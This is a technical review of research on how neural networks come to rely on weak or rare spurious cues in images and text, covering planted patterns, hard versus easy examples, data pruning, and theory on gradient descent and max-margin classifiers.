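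How often a property agrees with the label is not enough to predict how much a network will rely on that property. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find tumours in breast MRI scans, using data in which one other property correlated perfectly with the label. When that property was the scanner's magnetic field strength or whether the image was upside down, accuracy fell to 52 to 55% on unbiased test data. When it was ethnicity, menopause status or the type of surgery planned, accuracy stayed between 69 and 77%, compared with 77 to 82% for networks trained without a planted correlation. These experiments did not directly test weak biases.

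The evidence on biases near zero is less controlled for everyday photographs. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) compares how accurately a person's gender can be guessed from an image's correct labels and from a model's predicted labels. Even when the correct labels contained almost no information about gender, the predicted labels still contained some. The model may have amplified a weak bias, or it may have used unlabelled objects that were strongly associated with gender. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, only about 66% of the objects in COCO showed amplification.

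### Cues in text

Natural language offers many cues of moderate strength. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI in *UNMASK*. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. For a feature with two equally common values and balanced labels, that odds ratio would mean the feature matches the label about 63% of the time.

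Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten surface patterns that predicted a label, such as shared words or a negation in the second sentence. They had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's probability for that label fell. BERT, an early language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, relied on six.

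The pattern that neither model used paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its correlation was fairly strong, with an odds ratio of 10. As with the MRI scans, the strength of the correlation alone did not determine whether a model would use it.

The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the measured falls are upper limits for each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also discarded patterns below a minimum odds ratio, so they did not test the weakest correlations. They found no reliance on any of the 13 cues they could test in film reviews, but those cues were words that express the sentiment itself. Such words are close to core features, and a rewrite that preserves the sentiment is unlikely to change the answer much.

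Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested larger language models in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They used three methods to train Llama models of three sizes on pairs of good and bad answers, and compared training data with 10% and 90% "spuriousness". In one dataset, the good answers contained an irrelevant date and the bad ones did not. Raising spuriousness from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy in some tasks, but in others it made little difference or even raised accuracy.

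Shuieh and colleagues measured task accuracy but not reliance on the date, so the unchanged accuracy does not show that the models ignored the date. The bias in their 10% condition is also low in a different way from that of a 52% square. The date always marks the good answer in the affected pairs, and the bias is low only because few pairs are affected.

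## Models trained on strong correlations confined to a few examples

A network can learn a conspicuous spurious feature from only one to three training images if the feature always appears with the same label. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changes, and the errors appear only when the feature is present in images from other classes. How much the network relies on the feature also depends heavily on which training images contain it. In one experiment, the network relied on the feature almost completely when it appeared in a hundred images that were hard to recognise, but hardly at all when it appeared in a hundred easy ones.

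### A pattern on a handful of images

A face-recognition dataset included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the network trained on it gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background. This suggested that one picture might be enough for a network to learn a spurious correlation. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) cite this case in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* and set out to find how few examples such learning takes.

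The researchers used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The first two have 60,000 training images each and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. In each collection, they picked a target class, such as the digit zero or airplanes, and added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 of its images (at most 1,000 in CIFAR-10). No other class had the pattern.

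They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, three were random noise of increasing strength spread over the whole image, and one resembled the digit one. They drew the noise at random but added the same noise to every marked image.

Yang and colleagues measured reliance with a spurious score. The score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the network's probability for the target class by more than 0.1, which is one divided by the number of classes. This tests reliance directly, and it is sensitive because a rise of 0.1 often leaves the network's answer unchanged.

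With the strongest noise, marking three training images instead of none raised the score significantly for every dataset and both target classes reported. In some cases a single image was enough. The score rose on CIFAR-10 even though random image shifts during training changed the pattern's position.

Fainter patterns had less effect. A pattern's average score correlated with how much it changed the image, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets. For the strongest of the small marks, only the simplest type of network learned the correlation from fewer than 100 images, and the deeper networks used for CIFAR-10 hardly learned it. (Networks with more parameters were not consistently more vulnerable.) The "one to three examples" result therefore applies to a conspicuous pattern covering the whole image and doesn't extend to every small detail.

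Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, did find that networks learned a small detail from one image to some extent. They put a 5×5-pixel letter "A" in the corner of a single training image, then compared the trained network's response to that letter with its response to a random patch in the same position. They repeated this for 100 images per dataset. In the five most affected cases on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the letter raised the average probability of the associated label by 4 to 6 percentage points more than the random patch did.

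Those are the largest effects out of 100, so the typical effect was smaller. For some images it was absent or reversed, and changing only the random seed for training could change the result for the same image. A single small mark can therefore have an effect, but the effect is neither large nor reliable.

### Ordinary accuracy and accuracy with the pattern

Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Across all the networks, it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3% on MNIST, between 85.9 and 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and between 87.6 and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. These images don't contain the pattern, so the networks couldn't use it to classify them.

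Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. The strongest noise reduced accuracy even for networks that had never seen it in training, because noise makes any image harder to recognise, so that part of the loss doesn't reflect a learned correlation. Accuracy began to fall further once about 10 to 100 training images, or roughly 0.02 to 0.2% of the data, carried the pattern.

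Some patterns caused no such fall even with a fairly large number of marked images, but the networks still treated those images differently. Yang and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict, from a network's output, whether an image had been in its training set. When there were few marked images, this classifier generally did better on them than on the rest. This is a privacy problem, and it also means that a network can register a rare pattern without changing any of its answers.

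### Photographs in an unusual setting

Planted noise is unlike anything in collected data, so Yang and colleagues also used NICO++, a set of 55,838 photographs sorted into sixty kinds of object and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. They trained on 70% of the photographs and tested on the rest.

For each trial, they removed every training photograph in one context, then put back a few that showed one target class. For example, if the context were grass and the target were bicycles, the only grass in the training set would be behind bicycles. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and counted how many test photographs of other objects in that context it misclassified as the target. They repeated each setting five times and compared the counts with those from networks trained without any photographs in that context.

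Ten photographs, under 0.02% of the collection and about 0.03% of the training set, changed the count significantly in five of nine trials. If ten photographs had no effect and the trials were independent, five or more significant results would occur in about one of every 30,000 sets of nine trials.

In the other four trials, ten photographs were not enough to produce a significant change, even though the context predicted the class perfectly in training. This is only weak evidence that the network ignored the context, because five repetitions are too few to detect a small change reliably. Bicycles on grass also reached significance at 20 photographs, and every trial with grass or dim light did so by 100. The number needed probably varies with the object and the context, from ten or fewer to under a hundred in most of these trials. Significance doesn't measure the size of the change, so we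 can't tell from these trials how much damage ten photographs would do in use.

### Why the effect rises steeply from zero

Yang and colleagues explain the sensitivity to a few examples with a simple mathematical model of two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1. Every example has a core feature, which is a vector **c** for one class and −**c** for the other, plus random noise. A share γ of the +1 examples also carries a pattern **s** in a separate set of coordinates, which otherwise contain only noise. A linear predictor learns to predict the label by minimizing the average squared error.

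The quantity of interest is how much the output rises when the pattern is added. For small γ, and without any penalty on large weights, their equations give approximately:

rise = (γ/2) × (‖**s**‖²/σ_s²) × σ_c²/(σ_c² + ‖**c**‖²)

Here ‖**s**‖² and ‖**c**‖² are the squared lengths of the pattern and the core feature, and σ_s² and σ_c² are the variances of the noise around them. (The printed version of this approximation has the pattern's length in the last factor, where solving the equations gives the core feature's.)

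The first factor, γ/2, is the share of all training examples that have the pattern. The middle factor is the pattern's signal-to-noise ratio, which can be very large because the corner of an MNIST image is normally blank, so a mark there stands out against almost no noise. The last factor is how far the average prediction from the core feature alone falls short of the right answer. If the core feature left no error, the predictor would put no weight on the pattern.

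The table gives the exact rise, calculated from the same equations, when the core feature has squared length 1 and noise variance 0.5 and the pattern has squared length 5.

| Share of the +1 class with the pattern | Rise, signal-to-noise ratio 10 | Rise, signal-to-noise ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Adding the clear pattern to 1% of the class produces over 40% of the effect of adding it to half the class. For the noisy pattern, the figure is about 5%. Yang and colleagues call the steep rise a phase transition at zero, but the curve is continuous, so a small enough share still has a small effect. They warn that results for linear regression may not carry over to neural networks.

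Other theory supports the role of the error left by the core feature. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) analyses two richer mathematical models and features uncorrelated with the true label. Both models memorise such features more when their error on new data is higher.

### Partial remedies

The formula suggests two remedies. Adding random noise to the training inputs lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the pattern. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourages reliance on a feature that reduces the loss on only a few examples.

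Both helped in the experiments. On Fashion-MNIST with a small mark, a suitable amount of either one lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked test images, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the correlation completely. The right amount is also harder to choose in practice, because ordinary accuracy hardly reflects the problem and someone who doesn't know the pattern can't test for it.

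Other measures were less effective. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update, could not reduce the effect without lowering accuracy. Hartley and Tsaftaris found that none of three common measures against overfitting (dropout, data augmentation and batch normalisation) prevented a network from memorising a single letter. Stopping the training early didn't either, because memorisation began early.

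Removing the marked images after training also failed. Yang and colleagues continued training their networks without the marked images for another 70 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same. A method that estimates what the network would have been without those images did no better. This is a good reason to look for such examples before training, since the correct answers on the remaining data do little to make the network unlearn the pattern.

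### Hard and easy examples

Yang and colleagues chose at random which images to mark. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) asked whether it matters which images contain the cue, and found that it makes an extreme difference.

They first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and measured its error on each training image after ten passes through the data, counting images with large errors as hard. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images of one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. In one version the 100 images were the easiest of the class, and in another they were the hardest. To test the new network, they put the same line on every test image of a different class and counted how many it assigned to the class with the line.

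The network misclassified nearly all of those test images when the line had been on the hardest images, but almost none when it had been on the easiest, even with the widest of three lines. For sets of 100 images between these extremes, errors increased more than proportionally with difficulty.

Both networks learned to use the line within the first few passes over the training data. When the line was on easy images, it caused the network to misclassify many of the marked test images during the first half of training, but the network stopped relying on it as it learned the core features. The network trained with the line on hard images continued to rely on it as much or more.

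The amount of loss that the line can remove explains much of this. If the core features already give an image's label a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01, and the line can barely reduce it. If they give the label a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. A hundred images at 10% therefore have about 230 times as much loss to remove as a hundred at 99%.

A second possible reason is that the hardest images in a class are often atypical, and some may be mislabelled. A network can fit a picture labelled "airplane" that looks like a ship by learning that a line outweighs the appearance of a ship, which is the behaviour the test measures. On an easy picture of an airplane, the line and the appearance both indicate "airplane", so the network doesn't have to learn which outweighs the other.

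Mulchandani and Kim found a similar contrast in text. They removed all examples with negation words from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and added "never" to the end of 100 of the 191,504 remaining training examples. All 100 had the label "contradiction". The table shows worst-group accuracy on test examples from the other classes that also ended in "never".

| Training examples with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
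|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.2% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.0% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with easy core features do not contribute to spurious correlations. The 12-point loss with the easiest examples contradicts this, at least for text, although easy examples did contribute much less.

Hartley and Tsaftaris measured how much training on an image affects the network's prediction for that image, which is related to the image's difficulty. They compared this influence with how strongly the network memorised the letter. The two had a correlation of 0.43 on MNIST and none on the other two datasets. Adding the letter to the least influential MNIST image made it about as influential as the most influential one. Difficulty may matter less when only one image carries the cue, or the small effects in that study may be too noisy to reveal its role.

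### Rare, but not weak

Mulchandani and Kim describe their cues as weak signals, and in the line experiment "weak" means rare. The line's bias prevalence is only 0.002, but all 100 images that contain it belong to the same class, so it predicts their label perfectly.

Averaged over the whole dataset, a correlation that is strong in only a few examples looks weak. The mutual information between the line and the label is about 0.0046 nats, close to that of a background that matches the label 55% of the time when two labels are equally common. Such a background should reverse a model's answer only when the model already gave the two labels nearly equal probability, but the line on hard images reversed nearly every answer in the class that Mulchandani and Kim tested.

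An important difference is that a background with 55% agreement has many counterexamples, while the line has none. No training image has the line and a different label, so relying on the line causes no errors during training. The patterns Yang and colleagues studied had no counterexamples either. Adding the line or pattern to a few images from other classes might reduce the effect considerably, but neither study measured this.

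### Removing the hardest examples

If a few hard examples cause most of the reliance, removing those examples should eliminate most of it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to classify gender using photographs in which some men and no women wore glasses, then measured its accuracy on women with glasses. Even a small number of men with glasses in the training data reduced that accuracy sharply.

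Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses improved it significantly, with little change in overall accuracy. Removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not improve it, so the hardest 3% were enough to sustain the shortcut.

In the main text, 10% of the men wear glasses, but the appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 without, so it is unclear how rare the glasses were. The contrast between hard and easy examples doesn't depend on which figure is right, but if half the men wore glasses, the experiment did not test a rare cue.

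In practice, nobody may know that glasses are the problem. Mulchandani and Kim therefore propose removing the hardest examples of every class, whether or not they contain the cue. This can work if the examples with the cue are spread evenly from easy to hard, as they were in CelebA, because removing a small share of the hardest examples then removes the harmful ones among them. The method raised accuracy on women with glasses, and it also helped in a task with photographs of skis and dog sleds, where the two classes share cues such as snow and trees. It needs no labels for the cue, and Mulchandani and Kim did not tune its settings.

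The same procedure can backfire when a cue is common and strong. In Waterbirds, a matching background makes even an unusual bird easy to classify, so the hardest images are mainly those where the bird and background don't match, which are the images that discourage the model from relying on the background. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and remove the hardest examples only from groups with the cue associated with their class.

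With group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8 to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 92.5%. Removing hard images explains at most part of that gain, because the procedure also made the two classes equal in size, and Idrissi and colleagues had already reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% by tuning ordinary training. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9 to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.1%. Sagawa and colleagues' method did better there, with a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%.

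In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how badly removing examples without group labels can go. They used a similar difficulty score on ten benchmarks with known spurious correlations and kept only the easiest 40% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was lower than with a random 40% on nine of the ten, including Waterbirds, where it was 30.2% instead of 58.2%. They removed far more data than Mulchandani and Kim recommend, but the effect is in the direction the Waterbirds example suggests.

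The exception was the CelebA hair-colour task, where keeping the easiest images raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 79.0%. This is also the task where guessing from gender alone is right for only 55% of the training images. A single dataset is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that removing hard examples helps when the cue is not dominant.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also compared small training sets that each had equal numbers of examples from every group. On Waterbirds and a dataset of cars in city and country scenes, worst-group accuracy was similar or lower when they chose the hardest examples within each group instead of choosing at random. This supports the narrower claim that hard examples within a group can make a network less robust.

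Anyone removing hard examples therefore needs to know whether the hidden cue is common or rare, which is difficult if the cue is unknown. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to avoid this problem by scoring the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. They train one network to focus on the features it learns fastest, which they assume are spurious, and a second network on what the first leaves unexplained. They used both scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds training data, without group labels, and reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy.

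Their method is meant for strong correlations and, judging by their theory, may not work for rare ones. The theory assumes that the strength of the spurious feature, multiplied by 2*p* − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where *p* is the agreement rate. The multiplier is 0.9 at 95% agreement but only 0.1 at 55%, where the spurious feature would have to be more than ten times as strong as the core feature. A cue confined to 0.2% of the images gives an overall agreement rate even closer to 50%, however well it predicts the label where it appears.

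## Why gradient descent uses a weakly predictive feature

Gradient descent gives weight to a weak cue because that lowers the average training loss. If the core feature doesn't fully determine the label, using the cue is also statistically correct. If it does, the cue adds no information, but training can still leave some weight on the cue, partly because it lowers the loss from the first update and can let a classifier fit most of the examples with smaller weights. Both effects shrink as the agreement rate falls towards 50%, where they vanish, and they are small for a single cue with 55% agreement.

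### When the core feature leaves doubt

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the two are equally common, and the background suggests the right label 55% of the time. Suppose also that, among birds with the same label, the background is independent of the bird's appearance. The best classifier then computes the log-odds of a waterbird from the bird alone, adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, if the background suggests a waterbird, and subtracts the same amount if it suggests a landbird.

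| Probability from the bird alone | Background agrees | Background disagrees | Fall in average loss from using the background (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.0050 |
| 75% | 78.6% | 71.1% | 0.0038 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 0.0018 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0.0002 |

The gain is largest on images where the bird leaves the label most uncertain, and it is tiny but never quite zero on clear ones. This is also why a rare cue had much more effect on hard images than on easy ones.

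*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) proves the limiting case, in which the classifier has access only to the cue. Its expected loss is then lowest when it outputs ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) in favour of the label the cue indicates.

The same reasoning applies to continuous measurements. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, the core feature and the cue each equal the label (−1 or +1) plus random noise, with more noise in the cue. The best classifier divides each reading by the variance of its noise and adds the results, so it must use the cue. (The paper's formula divides by the standard deviation, but the log-odds of a Gaussian reading require the variance.) As the noise in the core feature shrinks to zero, so does the cue's share of the decision.

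If the two clues were not independent, for example because the light affected both the background and the bird's apparent colour, adding the full 0.20 would count some evidence twice.

The amount of doubt also depends on the network and how far its training has progressed. Before the first update, the network has no basis for classifying any image, so even a 55% cue is useful for all of them.

### When the core feature settles the label

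Nagarajan and colleagues asked why trained classifiers use a cue they don't need. They defined a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks that rule out the usual explanations. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and in use. The cue has only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label. The core feature and the cue occupy separate inputs, so a classifier can use one without the other.

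The simplest such task has two inputs, a core feature and a cue. The core feature always equals the label, which is −1 or +1. The cue equals the label with probability *p* and the opposite of the label otherwise. A dataset of any size contains only four different points, two from the majority group and two from the minority group.

The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. On these four points, it ignores the cue. Repeating a point doesn't change its distance from the boundary, so the agreement rate doesn't affect the classifier as long as each of the four points occurs at least once.

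Gradient descent on the usual loss approaches the max-margin classifier if training continues forever, and in the four-point task that classifier does not use the cue. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on this task for a long but finite time, however, the cue kept a noticeable share of the weight, and the share was larger at higher agreement rates. They attribute reliance on the cue in easy tasks to two properties of the data, statistical skew and geometric skew. The four-point task has only statistical skew.

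### Statistical skew: the effect of the first updates

If both weights start at zero, every example has the same loss, so the first update moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. This average is 1 for the core feature. For the cue it is *p* − (1−*p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is 0.90 at 95% agreement, 0.10 at 55%, 0.04 at 52% and zero at 50%.

As the classifier grows more confident, the loss on each example falls and the updates become smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this process exactly for a closely related loss, the exponential of minus the label times the output, and for very small steps. If *t* is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights satisfy:

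core weight + cue weight = ln(1 + 2*pt*)

core weight − cue weight = ln(1 + 2(1−*p*)*t*)

The first line is how strongly the classifier favours the right label on a majority example, and the second is the same for a minority example. Solving them for the ratio of the cue weight to the core weight gives:

| Agreement rate | At the start | *t* = 100 | *t* = 10,000 | *t* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
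| 52% | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Training a hundred times longer, from *t* = 100 to *t* = 10,000, only halves the ratio. Training a hundred times longer again, to *t* = 1,000,000, lowers it by about a third. At a learning rate of 0.001, which Nagarajan and colleagues used in their own run, reaching *t* = 10,000 would take ten million steps. In practice, training stops long before the ratio gets close to zero.

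Their explanation is that the model learns the correlation in the first updates, and the later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. In the exact solution, the later updates don't remove it at all. The cue weight keeps rising and levels off at half the log-odds, ½ ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is 0.10 at 55% agreement and 1.47 at 95%. The ratio of the cue weight to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically.

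Majority examples raise the cue weight, and minority examples lower it. There are fewer minority examples, but the classifier fits them less well, so each one has a larger effect on the update. The weight levels off at half the log-odds because the two effects cancel there.

Nagarajan and colleagues extended the result to easy-to-learn tasks with many core inputs, provided the core inputs have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. They compare how much the cue and the core features contribute to the output. For long training times, the ratio of the two lies between constant multiples of these expressions:

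lower: ln[(1+*p*) / (1+√(*p*(1−*p*)))] / ln *t*

upper: ln[*p*/(1−*p*)] / ln *t*

Both expressions are zero at *p* = 50%. Near 50%, halving the distance from 50% roughly halves the upper expression. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it gives the rate at which reliance declines but not the amount of reliance in a particular task.

In the squared-error model that Yang and colleagues used for rare patterns, the cue had no weight if the core feature left no error. Squared error reaches zero at a finite output, but the usual classification loss keeps falling as the output grows. The cue can therefore still reduce this loss even when the core feature predicts every label correctly.

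In the four-point task, this reliance never causes a mistake because the core weight is larger than the cue weight throughout training. The classifier therefore gets the minority examples right from the first update. With a 55% cue at *t* = 100, the output is 4.7 for majority examples and 4.5 for minority examples. An error would require another factor, such as a cue that is stronger in use than in training, or an image in which the core feature is hard to detect.

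### Testing statistical skew with duplicated images

To test for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to change the agreement rate without changing which points the dataset contained. They made two copies of each of 30,000 handwritten digits and gave every copy an extra image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so the agreement rate was 50%.

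They made a second dataset by repeating the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing one. Repetition adds no new points, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both datasets. But the network trained on the repeated images lost more accuracy when they changed the channel's strength and its correlation with the label at test time. That difference must come from how often the examples appear.

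They found the same with a deeper network and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, using coloured lines as the cue. Even the network trained on balanced data was not completely robust to changes in the lines. They suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn, so statistical skew probably isn't the whole explanation. In both experiments, the cue agreed with the label in about 90% of the skewed data. The experiments therefore confirm that the mechanism operates in neural networks but don't measure it for weak cues.

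### Geometric skew: fewer examples to fit the hard way

With more varied data than four points, a classifier can rely on the cue even after unlimited training. The max-margin classifier is also the one whose weight vector has the smallest norm, or length, among those that give every training example an output of at least 1 in favour of its label.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed that linear classifiers need a larger norm to fit more examples, both on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. In neural networks, they found that the weights also moved farther from their starting values as the number of examples grew. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples, but they report these increases without explaining them.

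This growth can make a shortcut economical. Suppose that fitting all the examples from the core features alone takes a norm of 10, and fitting only the minority group takes a norm of 1. A classifier could give the cue a weight of 1, which is enough to fit the majority. On minority examples the cue then contributes −1, so the core features have to contribute 2 instead of 1, which doubles their norm from 1 to 2. The total norm is √(1² + 2²), or 2.2, far below 10. (This assumes that the weights chosen for the minority don't put any majority examples on the wrong side.)

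If fitting the minority alone requires a norm of 9, a classifier that uses the same shortcut needs a norm of √(1² + 18²), or about 18, which is more than it needs without the shortcut. A much smaller weight on the cue might still reduce the norm slightly.

Nagarajan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Let κ be the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all examples. For a cue with values −1 and +1, the weight that the max-margin classifier gives it satisfies approximately:

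1 − 2√κ ≤ cue weight ≤ 1/κ − 1

With a cue weight of 1, reversing the cue changes the output by 2, which is enough to turn a correct output of 1 into −1. In the first example κ is 0.1, so the weight is at least 0.37, and a tighter bound in the proof raises this minimum to 0.78. In the second example κ is 0.9, so the weight is at most 0.11.

The theorem is much less informative for weak correlations. At 55% agreement, the minority group contains 45% of the examples, and fitting it probably takes a large part of the full norm. If κ is 0.9, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem limits how much the classifier relies on the cue but doesn't show that it uses the cue at all. The lower bound is positive only if κ is below a quarter, or below about a half with the tighter version. Strong correlations can meet that condition, but 55% agreement would meet it only if the required norm grew very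 quickly with the number of examples.

At exactly 50%, the two groups are equally large and come from the same distribution, so shortcuts in either direction save the same amount on average. In a particular dataset, one group may by chance contain harder examples, which can leave a small cue weight in either direction. The theorem's upper bound doesn't account for this symmetry, so it reaches zero only if fitting half the data requires the same norm as fitting all of it.

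In a small experiment on health data, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity, using features such as height, weight and habits. The cue was whether a person mainly used public transport. In the original data, it agreed with the label about 47% of the time, a correlation as weak as 53% agreement would be. The classifier gave the cue a weight of only 0.008 of the total norm and made no mistakes on the test data.

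They then selected 591 people so that the cue agreed with the label for all but 10 of them. The cue weight rose to 0.12 of the norm. Accuracy was 99.5% for test examples where the cue agreed with the label and 57.2% where it didn't. The biased sample was only about half the size of the original training set, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. They didn't train max-margin classifiers at intermediate agreement rates, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the drop shrinks as the correlation weakens.

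### A network that has to build its core feature

The linear classifiers in these examples are given the core feature as an input, whereas a neural network has to learn to compute it from the raw input and may be able to use a cue long before it can. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse one of the simplest cases of this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input is a list of −1s and +1s. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which agrees with the label with probability *p*, and the rest are random. The paper measures the strength of the correlation by λ = 1 − *p*, the share of minority examples, where the cue disagrees with the label.

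The network has one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces negative sums with zero and multiplies the result by its output weight. The network outputs the average of these products. Every training step uses a fresh batch of examples.

A neuron can help the network use the cue only if its cue weight and output weight have the same sign. Both weights are random at the start, so their signs differ in about half the neurons. In a very short first phase, training shrinks the cue weight in those neurons to zero and then reverses its sign.

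The cue weights then grow exponentially. While the network's outputs are still close to zero, the update to a neuron's cue weight is proportional to its output weight times ½ − λ, which equals *p* − ½. The output weight grows along with the cue weight, which makes the next update larger. The factor *p* − ½ is 0.45 at 95% agreement, 0.05 at 55% and 0.02 at 52%, so a 55% cue needs about nine times as many steps as a 95% cue to grow by the same factor.

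The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially at this stage. But the cue predicts the label by itself, so it gets a direct push from the first step. The corresponding push for XOR is smaller by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs. This difference puts the cue ahead, and the cue isn't yet slowing the learning of XOR.

The cue weight grows more slowly once the network becomes confident, because its update is then proportional to *p* minus the probability that the network gives to the label indicated by the cue. If the network makes no use of XOR, the weight stops growing when that probability equals *p*, so a network with a 55% cue stops at 55% confidence. The corresponding output is ln((1−λ)/λ), or ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), the same log-odds that Qiu and colleagues derived for a classifier with access only to the cue.

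### How much of the XOR analysis covers weak cues

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the alignment and the exponential growth for any fixed agreement rate above 50%, provided the input has enough dimensions. This covers a 52% cue in principle, but the theorem gives no usable figure for how many dimensions are enough. It also excludes agreement rates that approach 50% as the dimension increases. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a given network learns a very weak cue first.

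Their main theorem, about the rest of training, requires an extreme correlation. The minority share must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d, where d is the number of dimensions. The network then gets nearly all majority examples right and nearly all minority examples wrong, even after training on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without a cue. Once the network uses the cue to classify the majority examples confidently, those examples produce almost no gradient, and there are too few minority examples to teach it XOR.

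In simulations with 100 inputs and weaker correlations, however, the cue weights rose and then fell, and after about 500 steps several of the ten neurons began to learn XOR. The weaker the correlation, the more neurons did so. In runs with 50 neurons and a weak enough correlation, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly and no longer needed the cue weights, but they didn't disappear.

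LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze this recovery mathematically in a simplified case, a single neuron whose output weight always equals its cue weight. The cue weight first levels off. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2*p*(1−*p*) ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) until it overtakes the cue weight. The rate is 0.44 at 80% agreement, 0.28 at 95% and 0.09 at 99%, so a very strong cue considerably delays the learning of XOR.

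This account fails for weak cues. At 55% the formula gives a rate of only 0.10, and at 50% it gives zero, although networks can learn XOR without a cue. The error comes from the assumption about the output weight. A weak cue has a small weight, so the simplified neuron also has a small output weight, which slows the growth of the XOR weight. In a real network, the output weight can instead grow along with the XOR weight.

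The proofs also cover only one cue, one core feature and a network with a single hidden layer. They assume fresh examples at every training step, so they leave out effects that depend on fitting the same hard images repeatedly, including geometric skew.

### What remains after the network has learned the core feature

Qiu and colleagues used more complicated features to study the later stages of training. In one task, the label was the product of ten inputs, each −1 or +1, and the cue was the product of four others. They trained a network of 100 neurons on an unlimited supply of examples and tracked how well it had learned each feature.

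Their calculation for the start of training agrees with the result of the four-point task. If the cue and the core feature are equally complex, the initial gradient for the cue is 2*p* − 1 times the gradient for the core feature. A simpler cue has a larger gradient, which can more than make up for a low agreement rate.

The network sometimes makes progress on the cue and the core feature at the same time, rather than learning the cue first. This happened with "staircase" features, in which learning a simple part helps with the next, harder part.

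The time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until the cue's agreement rate reached about 80%, then rose steeply. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the feature. According to the theory, the delay occurs because once part of the network outputs the log-odds of the cue, the gradient for the core feature is only 4*p*(1−*p*) times what it would be without the correlation, where *p* is the agreement rate. This factor is 0.99 at 55% agreement, 0.64 at 80%, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%.

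A weak cue therefore removes little of the training signal for the core feature. This fits Bissoto and colleagues' coloured-square experiments, in which the networks learned both the objects and the colour. However, the calculation assumes unlimited data, while those networks learned from a fixed set of photographs.

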